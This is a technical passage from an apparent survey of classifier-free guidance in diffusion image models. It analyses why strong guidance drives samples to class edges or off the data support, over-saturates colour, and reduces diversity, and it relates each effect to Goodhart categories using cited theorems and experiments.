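The correct term raises each clean image's class probability to the power w and then averages the results, whereas guidance averages the probabilities first and then raises that average to the power w. Suppose a noisy image could have come from either of two equally likely clean images, one with a class probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. At w = 8, the correct order gives 0.215 and the guidance order gives 0.004. Guidance therefore underrates this ambiguous image by a factor of about 55 and pushes the sample away from such images much too hard. The correct term is hard to compute because it needs an average over all the clean images, so Lu and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate it.

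The mismatch occurs even with simple data. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) solved a case where the unconditional and conditional data are both bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 2 and 1. The tilted distribution has a variance of 2/(w + 1), while the deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise along the way, produces a variance of 2^(1 − w). At w = 5, these are 0.33 and 0.06. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives 0.22, so the result also depends on the choice of sampler, which makes no difference without guidance. In masked discrete diffusion, which generates sequences of symbols by filling in blanks, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that samples also depart from the tilted distribution at every scale above plain conditioning.

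### Two classes that do not overlap

Chidambaram and colleagues found an example in which tilting has no effect. Suppose there are two classes, and no image could belong to both. Every clean image in the target class has a class probability of 1, and every clean image in the other class has a class probability of 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes neither, so at every positive w the tilted distribution is the target class in its natural proportions. By Lu and colleagues' formula, the correct push does not grow with w either, but guidance still multiplies it by w.

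Chidambaram and colleagues filled two side-by-side squares evenly with points and guided the sampler towards the right-hand square. With plain conditional sampling, the samples filled that square evenly. As the guidance scale rose, they gathered along its right edge, the one farthest from the other square.

The denoised predictions show why. Let q be the probability that the noisy sample came from the other class. The unconditional prediction blends the two classes' predictions in the proportions 1 − q and q. Putting that blend into the CFG formula gives

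D_w = D_target + (w − 1) q (D_target − D_other)

The first term draws the sample towards the target class. The rest pushes it away from the other class, in proportion to how plausible that class still is. In a simpler version on a line, the target class is spread over the interval from 1 to 2 and the other class over the interval from −2 to −1. Under heavy noise, D_target is about 1.5, D_other is about −1.5 and q is about a half. At w = 8, the guided prediction is 12, six times as far from zero as the outermost data point.

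The sample first moves towards 12 and passes the target class. As it gets further from the other class, q shrinks and the push fades. D_target, which is always an average of points between 1 and 2, then pulls the sample back. Because the sample returns from outside, it reaches the outer edge of the target class first, and by then so little noise remains that it hardly moves again.

*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* gives an exact formula for where the deterministic sampler ends up. The probability of a finished sample x is proportional to

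p_w(x) exp( −½ w(w − 1) ∫ g(s)² ‖∇ log p(x_s | c) − ∇ log p(x_s)‖² ds )

Here x_s is the noisy sample at time s on the path that ends at x, both densities are those of the noisy data at that time, and g(s)² is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. The integral adds up how much the conditional and unconditional score functions differ along the path. They differ most where the other class is still plausible, so the formula penalizes samples whose paths passed close to that class. In the two-class example, tilting does not favour any part of the target class, so this penalty alone explains the crowding. The penalty's multiplier, w(w − 1)/2, is 1 at w = 2 and 28 at w = 8.

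Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that the crowding happens. For a target class on the interval from a to b and another class on its mirror image, the sample lands between

b (1 − 32/√ln(w − 1)) and b

with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−(w − 1)a²/(512β²)), where β limits how far the densities of the two classes can differ. The theorem needs enormous guidance scales, however. For the interval from 1 to 2, its conditions require a w about 19,000 digits long, and even then it only places the sample between roughly 1.7 and 2. Chidambaram and colleagues say that they made no effort to find the smallest scale that would do. The theorem establishes the direction of the drift, but its size at usable scales is a matter for experiment.

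The experiments do show this effect at ordinary scales. In the two squares, w = 4 crowded the samples most tightly before many began to go astray. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the team guided a trained network towards zeros and tracked the average path along the line from the other digits to the zeros. At high scales, this path also swung out and came back, and w = 4 again gave the best-looking digits. The team suggests choosing the largest scale at which the path doesn't turn back. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes a similar push in one dimension, where large scales drove paths away from the midpoint between two narrow classes.

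Having only two classes exaggerates the effect. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) finds that, with many classes in many dimensions, samples concentrate at the edge only for "surface classes", which lie on the outside of the whole arrangement. Two classes on a line are both on the outside. A class with neighbours on every side has no edge facing away from all of them.

Some classes have no edge to stop at. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 and 1, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a sample guided towards the right-hand class exceeds

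√w / 4

with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows. At w = 400, nearly every sample lies above 5, a value that the class itself exceeds about three times in 100,000 draws. The tilted distribution also moves outwards as w rises, but at w = 400 its peak has only reached about 3.

### Drift that gains nothing on the proxy

Edge-seeking does not appear to be a Goodhart effect in the two-class example. The proxy there is the probability that the finished sample belongs to the target class. This probability is already 1 everywhere in the class, so moving a sample to the edge does not raise it. The link between proxy and goal also holds at the edge, since a sample there still belongs to the class.

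The crowding is arguably causal Goodhart. Selecting samples by class probability, instead of steering towards it, would give the whole class in its natural proportions at any value of w. The selected and guided samples have identical proxy values, but only the guided ones are crowded, so steering must have caused the crowding. Guidance also raises the class probability while the sample is still noisy, because under heavy noise a point farther to the right is more likely to belong to the right-hand class. If that noisy class probability counts as a proxy for the final one, then guidance raises the proxy early on without raising the final class probability.

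This reading is possible, but it misidentifies the cause. Lu and colleagues' correct term applies the same power w to the same class probability, and it would produce no crowding. The drift therefore comes from the sampler's shortcut formula, not from the choice of proxy or how hard the user optimizes it. It resembles the numerical error caused by sampling steps that are too large, which belongs to no Goodhart type, except that smaller steps won't fix the drift. Edge-seeking with exact score functions is best treated as a separate effect.

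Whether this does any harm depends on the goal. An illustrator who asks for a dog gets an image that is more distinctly a dog, which may be an improvement. "Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective" suggests that guidance raises quality by keeping samples away from the ambiguous regions where different conditions meet. A researcher who wants samples that cover the whole class loses most of it, but that harm is a loss of diversity.

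The two bell curves are a less clear-cut case because the class probability still rises, from 99.75% at 3, near the peak of the tilted distribution, to 99.995% at 5. Samples do gain on the proxy by drifting outwards, but hardly enough to justify values the class almost never produces.

### How a small error throws samples off the support

So far the sample has always come back, but its return depends on D_target being right in a region where the network has seen almost no data. Chidambaram and colleagues built an example in which it is wrong there. They took the intervals from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1 and kept both score functions exact up to a distant point, R = ln(w − 1)/32. Beyond R, they replaced both with the score function of pure noise, as if the network had learned nothing about the data there. The conditional and unconditional predictions then agree, so nothing pushes the sample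 farther out or pulls it back. With a probability of at least 1 − exp(−(w − 1)/8), the sample reaches R and stops there for good.

Training would barely register this fault, because noisy versions of real images almost never lie beyond R. For any average error ε, however small, there is a guidance scale at which an error of that size can strand nearly every sample. The bound in the proof puts the scale at roughly

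ln w ≥ 45 √ln(1/ε)

The theorem states a much lower threshold, which does not follow from that bound. With an average error of one in a million, the formula gives a w of about 10^73, so this too proves only that the failure is possible. It also shows only that a small error in the wrong place can push samples off the support. A network with the same average error in a different place might return every sample to the support.

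A more recent theorem covers the opposite case, in which the score functions contain no error. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, prove that guided samples then converge to the support of the target class from any starting point and at any guidance scale of 1 or more. Their theorem applies in any number of dimensions, to any finite number of classes, and to samplers with or without fresh noise. It makes these assumptions:

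- Each class occupies a bounded, closed and convex region, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
- Each region has some volume, and no two regions overlap.
- The target class has a positive share of the data, and its density never falls below some positive minimum anywhere in its region.

The proof treats each class as exerting a force on the sample. The target class attracts it and the others repel it, and with a large w it isn't obvious which force will be stronger. Attraction eventually dominates. Once the remaining noise σ is small enough, the distance to the target region shrinks at a rate of at least 1/(4σ²) times the distance itself. The factor 1/(4σ²) grows without limit as the noise vanishes, so even a sample that has moved far away returns by the end of sampling.

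Cao and colleagues extend the result to samplers that take finite steps, provided the steps are small enough. How small they must be depends on the data and on w, and the proof suggests that stronger guidance may need smaller steps. They conclude that implausible samples come from errors in the score functions or from steps that are too large, not from guidance itself.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about error. Chidambaram and colleagues allow a large error where training data are scarce, as long as the average error is small. Cao and colleagues assume no error, but add that their result would still hold if the error stayed below a small enough bound at every point. Training is meant to make the error small on average, and they do not know how to extend their result to that weaker condition, because guided samples pass through different places from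 the noisy images the network was trained on.

The theorem also assumes that each class forms a convex region, which photographs of dogs do not do in pixel space, because the average of two of them is a double exposure and not a photograph of a dog. The assumption matters because the denoised prediction is an average of clean images, and such an average is certain to belong to the class only if the class is convex. Cao and colleagues ran guided samplers on non-convex classes in two dimensions, and the samples still ended up on the target. They conjecture that the theorem holds without convexity, under mild conditions. They also point out that many image models work with compressed representations, in which classes may form simpler clusters.

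### When the unconditional model is too simple

The error need not lie far from the data. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, observe that unconditional models produce much worse images than conditional ones, which suggests that they are cruder. They therefore describe the conditional data as a set of clusters and the unconditional model as a single bell curve. In one of their examples, the clusters are centred on −3 and 3, and the bell curve on 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy that CFG raises, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, is then

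log cosh(3x) − 4.5

This increases from the nearly empty middle towards each cluster, as it should, but it keeps increasing on the far side, where there are no data. At w = 3, Pfrommer and colleagues' solution puts half of the right-hand samples beyond about 8, although the data rarely go past 6. Cao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because the unconditional score function is wrong.

In this model, guidance magnifies each cluster's distance from the unconditional average. A second effect partly offsets this by pulling samples towards the point that the sampler reaches when it starts from zero noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B and models trained on ImageNet, higher guidance scales pushed samples along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. This is evidence that the model correctly predicts which way samples move,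 but it does not show that they had left the support.

### The type of off-support distortion

Off-support distortion is extremal Goodhart, in the form that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Like the head teacher's straight line, a network's score function can be accurate where data are plentiful and wrong in the regions that strong guidance reaches. In Pfrommer and colleagues' example, the proxy also rises with distance in a nearly straight line. It is a good guide between the middle and the clusters but a bad one beyond them.

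The exact-score theorem is the main reason for this verdict. It shows that with the same guidance formula and scale, but no error in the score, samples return to the support. That rules out a change of regime, in which even a perfect model of ordinary images would not help. It also counts against a causal diagnosis, because although guidance moves the sample into unfamiliar regions, the damage depends on what the network predicts there. Regressional Goodhart would require errors to be just as common among ordinary samples, but in Chidambaram and colleagues' example the error lies almost entirely outside them.

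The proxy does not detect a stranded sample, because the sample is far from the other class and so has a class probability close to 1. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of image models, where a classifier-based check passes any image with the right label, even one outside the region of real images.

For photographs, we can only infer whether samples leave the support of the data, because nobody has the exact score functions. Chidambaram and colleagues tried classifier guidance on ImageNet at scales up to 25. The average path never turned back as it had with the digits, and the samples kept moving away from the other classes as the scale rose. As a rough measure of departure from the support, the team recorded how far pixel values went beyond the range that a screen can display. The largest scale with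 no such excess was 5, and its images looked the best. But an image can be outside the support even if all its pixel values are within the displayable range. The sampler also took only 25 steps, so some of the excess could be step-size error. Repeating the experiment with several hundred steps would help to separate that error from the effect of guidance.

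## Over-saturated colour and contrast

As the guidance scale rises, colours become over-saturated, highlights burn out to white and compositions become simpler. At still higher scales, pixel values exceed the range a screen can display. Video models have the same problem, and *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reports saturated colour when the scale is raised uniformly.

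### Measuring colour

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, introduced two simple measures. For saturation, they convert each picture from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value (HSV), then average the saturation channel. A pixel's saturation is

(largest − smallest) / largest

where the terms are the largest and smallest of its three colour values. Any grey has a saturation of 0, and pure red has a saturation of 1. For contrast, they convert the picture to greyscale and take the standard deviation of its pixel values, known as RMS contrast.

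Saturation and contrast both rise when colours move away from mid-grey. On a scale from 0 to 1, a dull orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 has a saturation of 0.33. Doubling each value's distance from 0.5 gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which raises the saturation to 0.57. Doing the same to every pixel doubles the picture's contrast.

Saturation also depends on the subject. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, measured an average saturation of 0.37 for Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, when it ignored the prompt (w = 0). The average was 0.31 at w = 5 and 0.39 at w = 15. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing pictures made from the same prompts. A lower value isn't always better, since a grey picture has zero saturation.

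### Early fixes

The first remedies corrected the guided prediction after guidance had over-saturated it. Imagen, a text-to-image model Google announced in 2022, used dynamic thresholding. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction to the field, describes the core of the method as clipping each denoised prediction at a percentile of its own values. The sampler then divides by that limit to bring the values back into range. If pixel values should run from −1 to 1 and the chosen percentile is 1.6, a value of 1.2 becomes 0.75 and anything above 1.6 becomes 1. According to Sadat and colleagues, the results tend to lack detail. The method also assumes that the model works directly on pixels, but many models work on a latent, a compressed representation that a decoder turns into a picture at the end.

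CFG Rescale works on latents too. It computes the guided prediction as usual, then shrinks its standard deviation towards that of the conditional prediction. In a visual comparison on Stable Diffusion XL, Sadat and colleagues found that it still left images over-saturated at high guidance scales.

### The part of the update that turns up the contrast

Sadat and colleagues looked for the cause inside the guidance formula. Write Δ for the difference between the two predictions, D_cond − D_uncond. CFG then becomes

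D_w = D_cond + (w − 1) Δ

A picture is a long list of numbers, so D_cond and Δ are both vectors, and Δ splits into two parts at right angles. One part is parallel to D_cond, which makes it a multiple of D_cond:

Δ∥ = k D_cond, where k = (Δ · D_cond) / (D_cond · D_cond)

The other part, Δ⊥, is whatever remains. Adding only the parallel part gives

D_cond + (w − 1) Δ∥ = [1 + (w − 1) k] D_cond

If Δ∥ points the same way as D_cond, then k is the ratio of their lengths, and the prediction is multiplied by

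1 + (w − 1) |Δ∥| / |D_cond|

This gain is above 1 whenever w is above 1. Models usually code mid-grey as zero, so multiplying a prediction by the gain pushes every colour away from grey.

A two-pixel picture shows the split. Let D_cond be (0.4, −0.2), one light pixel and one dark, and let D_uncond be (0.3, −0.1). Then Δ is (0.1, −0.1) and k is 0.3, so the parallel part is (0.12, −0.06) and the orthogonal part is (−0.02, −0.04). At w = 4, applying only the parallel part gives (0.76, −0.38), the same picture with 1.9 times the contrast. Applying only the orthogonal part gives (0.34, −0.32), a different picture in which the second pixel is almost as dark as the first is light.

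How much the gain compounds over several steps depends on the network. Suppose that k is always 0.05, so the gain is 1.15 at w = 4 and 1.7 at w = 15, and that each step halves the noise, which moves the sample halfway to the guided prediction. If each new conditional prediction reproduces the picture left by the previous step, a pixel that should end at 0.4 reaches 0.53 after four steps at w = 4. At w = 15, it goes through 0.54, 0.73 and 0.98 to 1.33, which is outside the displayable range. If the network instead predicts 0.4 at every step, the gains don't compound, and the pixel finishes at 0.46 or 0.68. Real networks probably fall between these cases, because they have learned to predict realistic pictures but start each step from a picture that guidance has already brightened.

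### Adaptive projected guidance

As a remedy, Sadat and colleagues propose adaptive projected guidance (APG), which discards or reduces the parallel part. APG also caps the length of Δ, because they show that CFG amounts to a step of gradient ascent on half the squared distance between the two predictions, which has no maximum. Finally, it adds "reverse momentum", which subtracts a fraction of the previous updates from the current one.

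Their comparison covered five models:

| Model | Scale (w) | Saturation, CFG → APG | Contrast, CFG → APG | FID, CFG → APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 10.42 → 6.49 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.23 → 0.21 | 8.65 → 4.94 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 19.14 → 9.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 27.53 → 22.21 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.17 | 26.29 → 25.35 |

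APG images matched their conditions about as well as CFG images did. A classifier recognised the intended class in 96% of APG images and 97% of CFG images, and the CLIP score for prompt matching was 0.31 for both. In a separate comparison with 100 real photographs, the colour values of CFG images clustered at the ends of the range, while those of APG images were distributed more like those of the photographs.

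Projection accounts for less of APG's reduction in saturation than the method's name suggests. On EDM2-S, saturation was 0.46 with CFG, 0.33 with full APG, and 0.37 with APG's cap and reverse momentum but no projection, so those two changes were enough for most of the improvement. Both weaken guidance. The cap does so directly, and reverse momentum does so whenever successive updates point the same way. With the momentum setting used for EDM2-S, a constant update settles at 1/1.75, or 57%, of its original size, which reduces w = 4 to an effective value of about 2.7. Projection and momentum without the cap gave 0.34, so the effects of the three changes overlap and can't be divided into fixed shares. The evidence for projection alone is a set of example pictures, in which the orthogonal part improved detail without garish colour and the parallel part did little except add saturation.

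Song and Lai later tested APG and found that it reduced saturation less than the original study had. At w = 15, saturation fell from 0.39 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion XL and only from 0.48 to 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used 20 sampling steps for every model, and their starting figure for Stable Diffusion XL was well above the 0.28 in the original study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

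### Broad areas of colour

Song and Lai trace over-saturation to an image's low frequencies, which are its large shapes and smooth areas of colour. When they removed the high frequencies (edges and texture) from the model's predictions at every step, the images lost detail but remained over-saturated. They then compared the low frequencies at each step with those at the step before. Setting the low frequencies to zero in the regions that had changed least gave plausible colours, but doing so in the regions that had changed most didn't fix the over-saturation and sometimes ruined the image.

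The proposed explanation is that small adjustments in the same direction accumulate. A pixel that starts at 0.5 and receives an adjustment of +0.01 at each of 20 steps ends at 0.7. If guidance multiplies each adjustment by 5, it ends at 1.5. Adjustments that alternate, such as +0.3 and then −0.2, largely cancel. This is simplified, because the network sees the altered picture and can correct it. The zeroing experiment also removes the whole low-frequency prediction from a region, including the guidance, so it is more convincing evidence of where the problem occurs than of why.

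Their remedy roughly halves the low-frequency guidance in slowly changing regions. On Stable Diffusion 3 at w = 10, it lowered saturation from 0.44 to 0.37, compared with 0.42 for APG, and barely changed the CLIP measure. Accumulation could also explain why reverse momentum helps, since reverse momentum weakens what guidance added at earlier steps.

In *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales*, Sadat, Vontobel and colleagues (2025) gave low and high frequencies separate guidance scales, then raised one while holding the other at 1. Raising the low-frequency scale was the main cause of over-saturation, but also the main reason pictures matched their prompts better. Raising the high-frequency scale mostly improved detail and left the colours natural. Turning down all low-frequency guidance would therefore reduce the unwanted colour but also weaken the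 guidance towards the prompt. Projection is more selective because it removes one direction, an overall magnification of the picture, and leaves other changes to its large shapes in place.

### Saturation under autoguidance

Over-saturation also appears under autoguidance, which gives both predictions the same condition. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026) guided an ImageNet model away from one of its own early checkpoints, and samples became over-saturated above about w = 2. Over-saturation therefore does not require amplifying a class condition, although an undertrained checkpoint may respond less to the class label, in which case autoguidance would still amplify the label a little.

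Razavi and colleagues split the autoguidance update in the same way as APG, but separately at each position in the latent. The parallel part made up 50 to 60% of the update's length. This is weak evidence for the gain explanation because the latent has only four numbers at each position, and in four dimensions the parallel part of a randomly chosen direction is about 50% of its length (as a root mean square). A random parallel part would also shorten the prediction as often as it lengthened it, so the size of the parallel part alone doesn't show that guidance keeps increasing the contrast.

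Projected autoguidance is the better test of whether the parallel part of the update causes saturation, because it removes only that part and has neither a cap nor momentum. It raised the usable scale from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3. The parallel part therefore contributes to saturation, but something else must cause the rest. One candidate is the excess variance that predictions have above Backour and colleagues' variance-matched scale, since extra variation within a picture is extra contrast, whichever part of the update it comes from.

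### Steps that are too large

Zhang (2026), in *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator*, attributes part of the saturation to the sampler, which computes the guided prediction once per step and holds it fixed until the next. If the sampler went from heavy noise to none in a single step, its output would be exactly D_w, the over-bright extrapolation. In Zhang's model, where the data are Gaussian and the class has zero variance in the direction that distinguishes it, a sampler with infinitely small steps would produce D_cond instead.

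Zhang's repair changes one coefficient, the multiple of Δ added to the ordinary conditional step. If r is the ratio of the new noise level to the old one, this coefficient is (w − 1)(1 − r) under CFG and r − r^w after the repair. At w = 9, a step that halves the noise (r = 0.5) adds 4Δ under CFG but about 0.5Δ after the repair. For a step that removes 1% of the noise, the two are nearly equal, at 0.080Δ and 0.076Δ.

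Zhang tested the repair on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, at w = 9 with only eight steps. In a run of 50,000 images, the 95th percentile of the per-image share of out-of-range pixel values fell from 57% to zero. A classifier recognised the intended class in 94.8% of images, down from 95.1%. FID improved from 27.86 to 20.88, but the kernel inception distance (KID), a related measure, worsened from 0.0108 to 0.0177.

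A pure step-size error should shrink as the steps get smaller, but this one didn't over the range Zhang tested. For one class at w = 9, the median share of out-of-range pixel values under CFG was 38% with 8 steps and at least 43% with 32. Zhang's theory implies that this w needs about 90 equal steps on a logarithmic noise scale, so 32 may still be too few. But the repaired sampler's final images were no closer than ordinary CFG's to those from a 512-step CFG run, so some of the repair's benefit may come from following a gentler path than CFG prescribes. Sadat and colleagues ran CFG on DiT-XL/2 with five samplers, and the saturation was 0.42 or 0.43 with all of them. Coarse steps probably make saturation worse, but they don't appear to be its main cause.

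### Extremal Goodhart or arithmetic

Over-saturation would be an extremal Goodhart effect if strong guidance pushes values outside the range on which the denoiser and decoder were trained, and the images go wrong as a result. *Angle Domain Guidance* offers some support for this explanation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the length of the final latent grew with the guidance scale, and longer latents decoded to more saturated images. The paper proposes rotating the prediction towards the condition instead of stretching it, and limiting its length to √2 times that of the conditional prediction.

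*Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. Some errors in a score function move samples around within the distribution on which the network was trained, without changing that distribution. Guidance changes the distribution of noisy samples, and the same errors can then distort it. When Luo and colleagues filtered such errors out of a CIFAR-10 model, objects kept their structure better under strong guidance. They offer this only as a possible explanation for degraded samples, and it bears less directly on colour.

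Saturation may instead be an arithmetic side effect of the update rule. If so, it should appear even when the network makes no errors, and removing it should not require weakening the pressure towards the condition.

The success of projection fits both diagnoses. It could work by removing a multiplication that was never useful (the arithmetic diagnosis) or by keeping samples out of the region where the network fails (the extremal diagnosis). The measured proxy barely changed, which favours the arithmetic diagnosis. APG images matched their classes and prompts almost as well as CFG images, so a high proxy value doesn't require garish colour. This evidence is limited because a classifier that is already right 97% of the time leaves little room to measure the effect of further pressure, and because APG's cap and momentum do weaken guidance. Projected autoguidance weakens only the parallel part,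 but it solves just some of the problem.

Sadat and colleagues tested CFG with exact score functions on two narrow Gaussian clusters in 500 dimensions. The clusters are so far apart that tilting the distribution should leave each almost unchanged, yet strong guidance moved the samples outwards, away from their cluster's true centre. *Angle Domain Guidance* proves a similar result for classes on the outside of a Gaussian mixture. Neither case involves an unreliable network or decoder. APG corrected the drift in the two-cluster experiment, but this is weak evidence about photographs, because the clusters lie on opposite sides of zero and the drift was almost entirely parallel to the prediction.

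Ordinary over-saturation is therefore best classed as a side effect of the formula rather than a Goodhart effect. It begins while all the values are still in range, as in the example of the dull orange pixel, and it appears even with exact score functions and when nobody amplifies a condition. Steering causes it, as it causes the drift to the edge of the data, but the measured proxy stays high when the excess colour is removed. Whether it counts as damage depends on the user, since some people like vivid colour and some preference models score it highly.

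The extremal diagnosis fits better once values go out of range. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, values far outside the range in a finished image are a sign of network errors, coarse steps or both, at least for convex classes. The gain in the formula pushes the sample out of range, where the network's errors can then add distortions that adjusting the contrast would not undo.

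## Loss of diversity

Loss of diversity is visible only in a set of pictures, unlike over-saturated colours, which can be seen in a single picture. The set might be everything a model produces for one prompt from different starting noise, or ten thousand pictures of dogs. At high guidance scales, the pictures in such a set become alike. Whole varieties, called modes, may disappear, so that a set of dog pictures contains no terriers. Variation within a mode may also shrink, so that all the terriers sit facing the camera.

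Each common measure of diversity captures only part of this. Recall is the share of real images that have a generated image close by, as judged by an image-recognition network. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) detects missing modes using recall and LPIPS, the average perceptual difference between pairs of generated images. A pairwise average can be high even when modes are missing, since images of only huskies and dachshunds may differ more on average than images of ten breeds. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. It is 1 for identical copies and equals the number of images if they have nothing in common. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) cautions that the score can depend on the size of the set, so comparisons need sets of equal size. Theorists mostly use entropy, which measures how widely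 a probability distribution is spread.

### Narrowing without any error

Diversity falls even when guidance works perfectly. Suppose that one feature of a picture, x, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 when nobody guides the model. The condition favours values near 3, with a likelihood of exp(−(x − 3)²/2). Raising the likelihood to the power w and multiplying by the original density gives a tilted distribution proportional to

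exp(−x²/2) × exp(−w(x − 3)²/2)

Collecting the terms in x shows that this is another bell curve, with

mean = 3w/(1 + w) and variance = 1/(1 + w)

Raising w from 1 to 9 increases the mean from 1.5 to 2.7 and reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.1. The proxy, the average log-likelihood, rises from about −1.4 to −0.1, while the entropy falls by 0.8 nats. This loss of diversity occurs even though the likelihood is exact, the sampler is perfect and every sample is within the support.

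Exact tilting can also nearly remove a mode. If a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one of two equally common breeds and 0.6 for the other, the second breed's share of samples falls from 40% at w = 1 to less than 4% at w = 8.

In practice, guidance only approximates the tilted distribution, and it can narrow the output much more than exact tilting would. Bradley and Nakkiran's calculation for the deterministic sampler gives a variance of 0.5^w for the feature x. At w = 9 this is about 0.002, a fiftieth of the variance under exact tilting.

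### How sampling loses modes and variation

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, proved that this narrowing occurs for any data made up of Gaussian clusters with the same covariance (the same size and shape). Guidance then raises the classifier's confidence along every sampling path and lowers the entropy of the output, though they could not prove the loss of entropy for the sampler that adds fresh noise at each step.

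In that analysis each class is a single cluster, so a class can't lose some of its modes. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) gave the class several clusters in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, and treated the unconditional data as one broad bell curve centred on zero. They found that sampling goes through three stages, which they call direction shift, mode separation and concentration.

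During the direction shift, the noise is too heavy to tell the clusters apart, so the conditional prediction is close to the average of the whole class. The unconditional prediction is close to zero. Suppose 70% of the class lies around 3 and 30% around −3, so the average is 1.2. Plain conditional sampling initially moves samples towards 1.2, but guidance at w = 5 moves them towards 6, which carries many more of them to the larger cluster's side.

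As the noise falls, the modes separate and each sample settles into a cluster. Jin and colleagues proved, for two clusters and under mild assumptions, that samples in a certain region still reach the smaller cluster, and that this region is the same at every guidance scale. But strong guidance has already moved most samples out of the region during the previous stage. In the final stage, called concentration, guidance draws samples in the same cluster closer together than plain conditional sampling would, which makes fine details uniform.

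Separate experiments tested the two damaging stages, early and late sampling. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and palettes. In the late-guidance test, samples started from identical noise and received small random changes partway through. The mean squared difference between the resulting images was 0.0103 with weak guidance throughout and 0.0025 with strong late guidance. Both results fit the theory, but each comes from a single prompt.

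Pfrommer and colleagues give an exact formula for their similar model, in which guidance magnifies the clusters. The formula multiplies the magnified density by a factor proportional to

exp( −(w − 1)/(2w) × ‖z(x)‖² )

where z(x) is the starting noise that leads to sample x, measured in units of the noise's usual spread. The magnified density is what the sampler would produce if its starting noise had w times the usual variance. Ordinary starting noise lies closer to zero than that, so the samples concentrate around the image that the sampler would make from zero noise.

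This concentration has a limit. The multiplier (w − 1)/(2w) is one third at w = 3 and never reaches a half, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the factor never becomes narrower than a bell curve with the clusters' own covariance. But the limit doesn't protect a small cluster. Take two clusters at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and put 30% of the class in the left one. Extending their one-dimensional solution to unequal clusters gives the left cluster a share of approximately

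Φ( √w × Φ⁻¹(0.3) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The share falls from 30% at w = 1 to 15% at w = 4 and 6% at w = 9. The tilted distribution would lose this cluster even faster, keeping only 3% of it at w = 4. The loss therefore begins with the proxy. A single bell curve cannot represent the two clusters, so the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) is higher wherever the class is denser, and CFG favours common varieties over rare ones.

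Pfrommer and colleagues tested the concentration on FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts whose images split almost evenly between two modes at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated images from the same 512 starting noises at each value of w. A real network often produces broken images from zero noise, so they approximated zero noise by removing the large-scale structure from ordinary noise. As w rose, a growing share of the images fell into the same mode as the zero-noise image, though some stayed in the other mode.

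Both models assume that the unconditional prediction is crude. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) supports this assumption with experiments on small networks, in which unconditional diffusion models fitted the data worse as the number of clusters grew.

*Guidance as Variance Matching* instead attributes the loss to errors that neighbouring samples share. A trained network is a smooth function, so it makes similar errors on similar noisy images. Guidance amplifies the difference between two networks' errors, which can push a whole neighbourhood of samples into the same mode. Backour and colleagues tested this on their ten Gaussian clusters. Their sampler used the exact average and covariance of the possible clean images and added random variation at each step. When they made nearby samples share this variation, the output concentrated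 on fewer clusters but stayed on real ones. Raising w with a pair of trained networks had much the same effect.

These explanations differ on which modes survive. In Jin and colleagues' model, the larger cluster survives, whereas shared errors could favour any cluster, depending on the training run. Retraining the same network with a different random seed would help to distinguish the explanations, because the surviving modes should change if shared errors are the cause.

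### The case that high dimension prevents the loss

*Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this damage occurs only in examples with few dimensions. The paper studies two Gaussian classes whose distance apart grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, using exact score functions. Early in sampling, the noisy sample could still belong to either class, and guidance pushes it towards the wanted one. Once only that class is plausible, the unconditional score function matches the conditional one, so guidance, which amplifies the difference between them, has no further effect.

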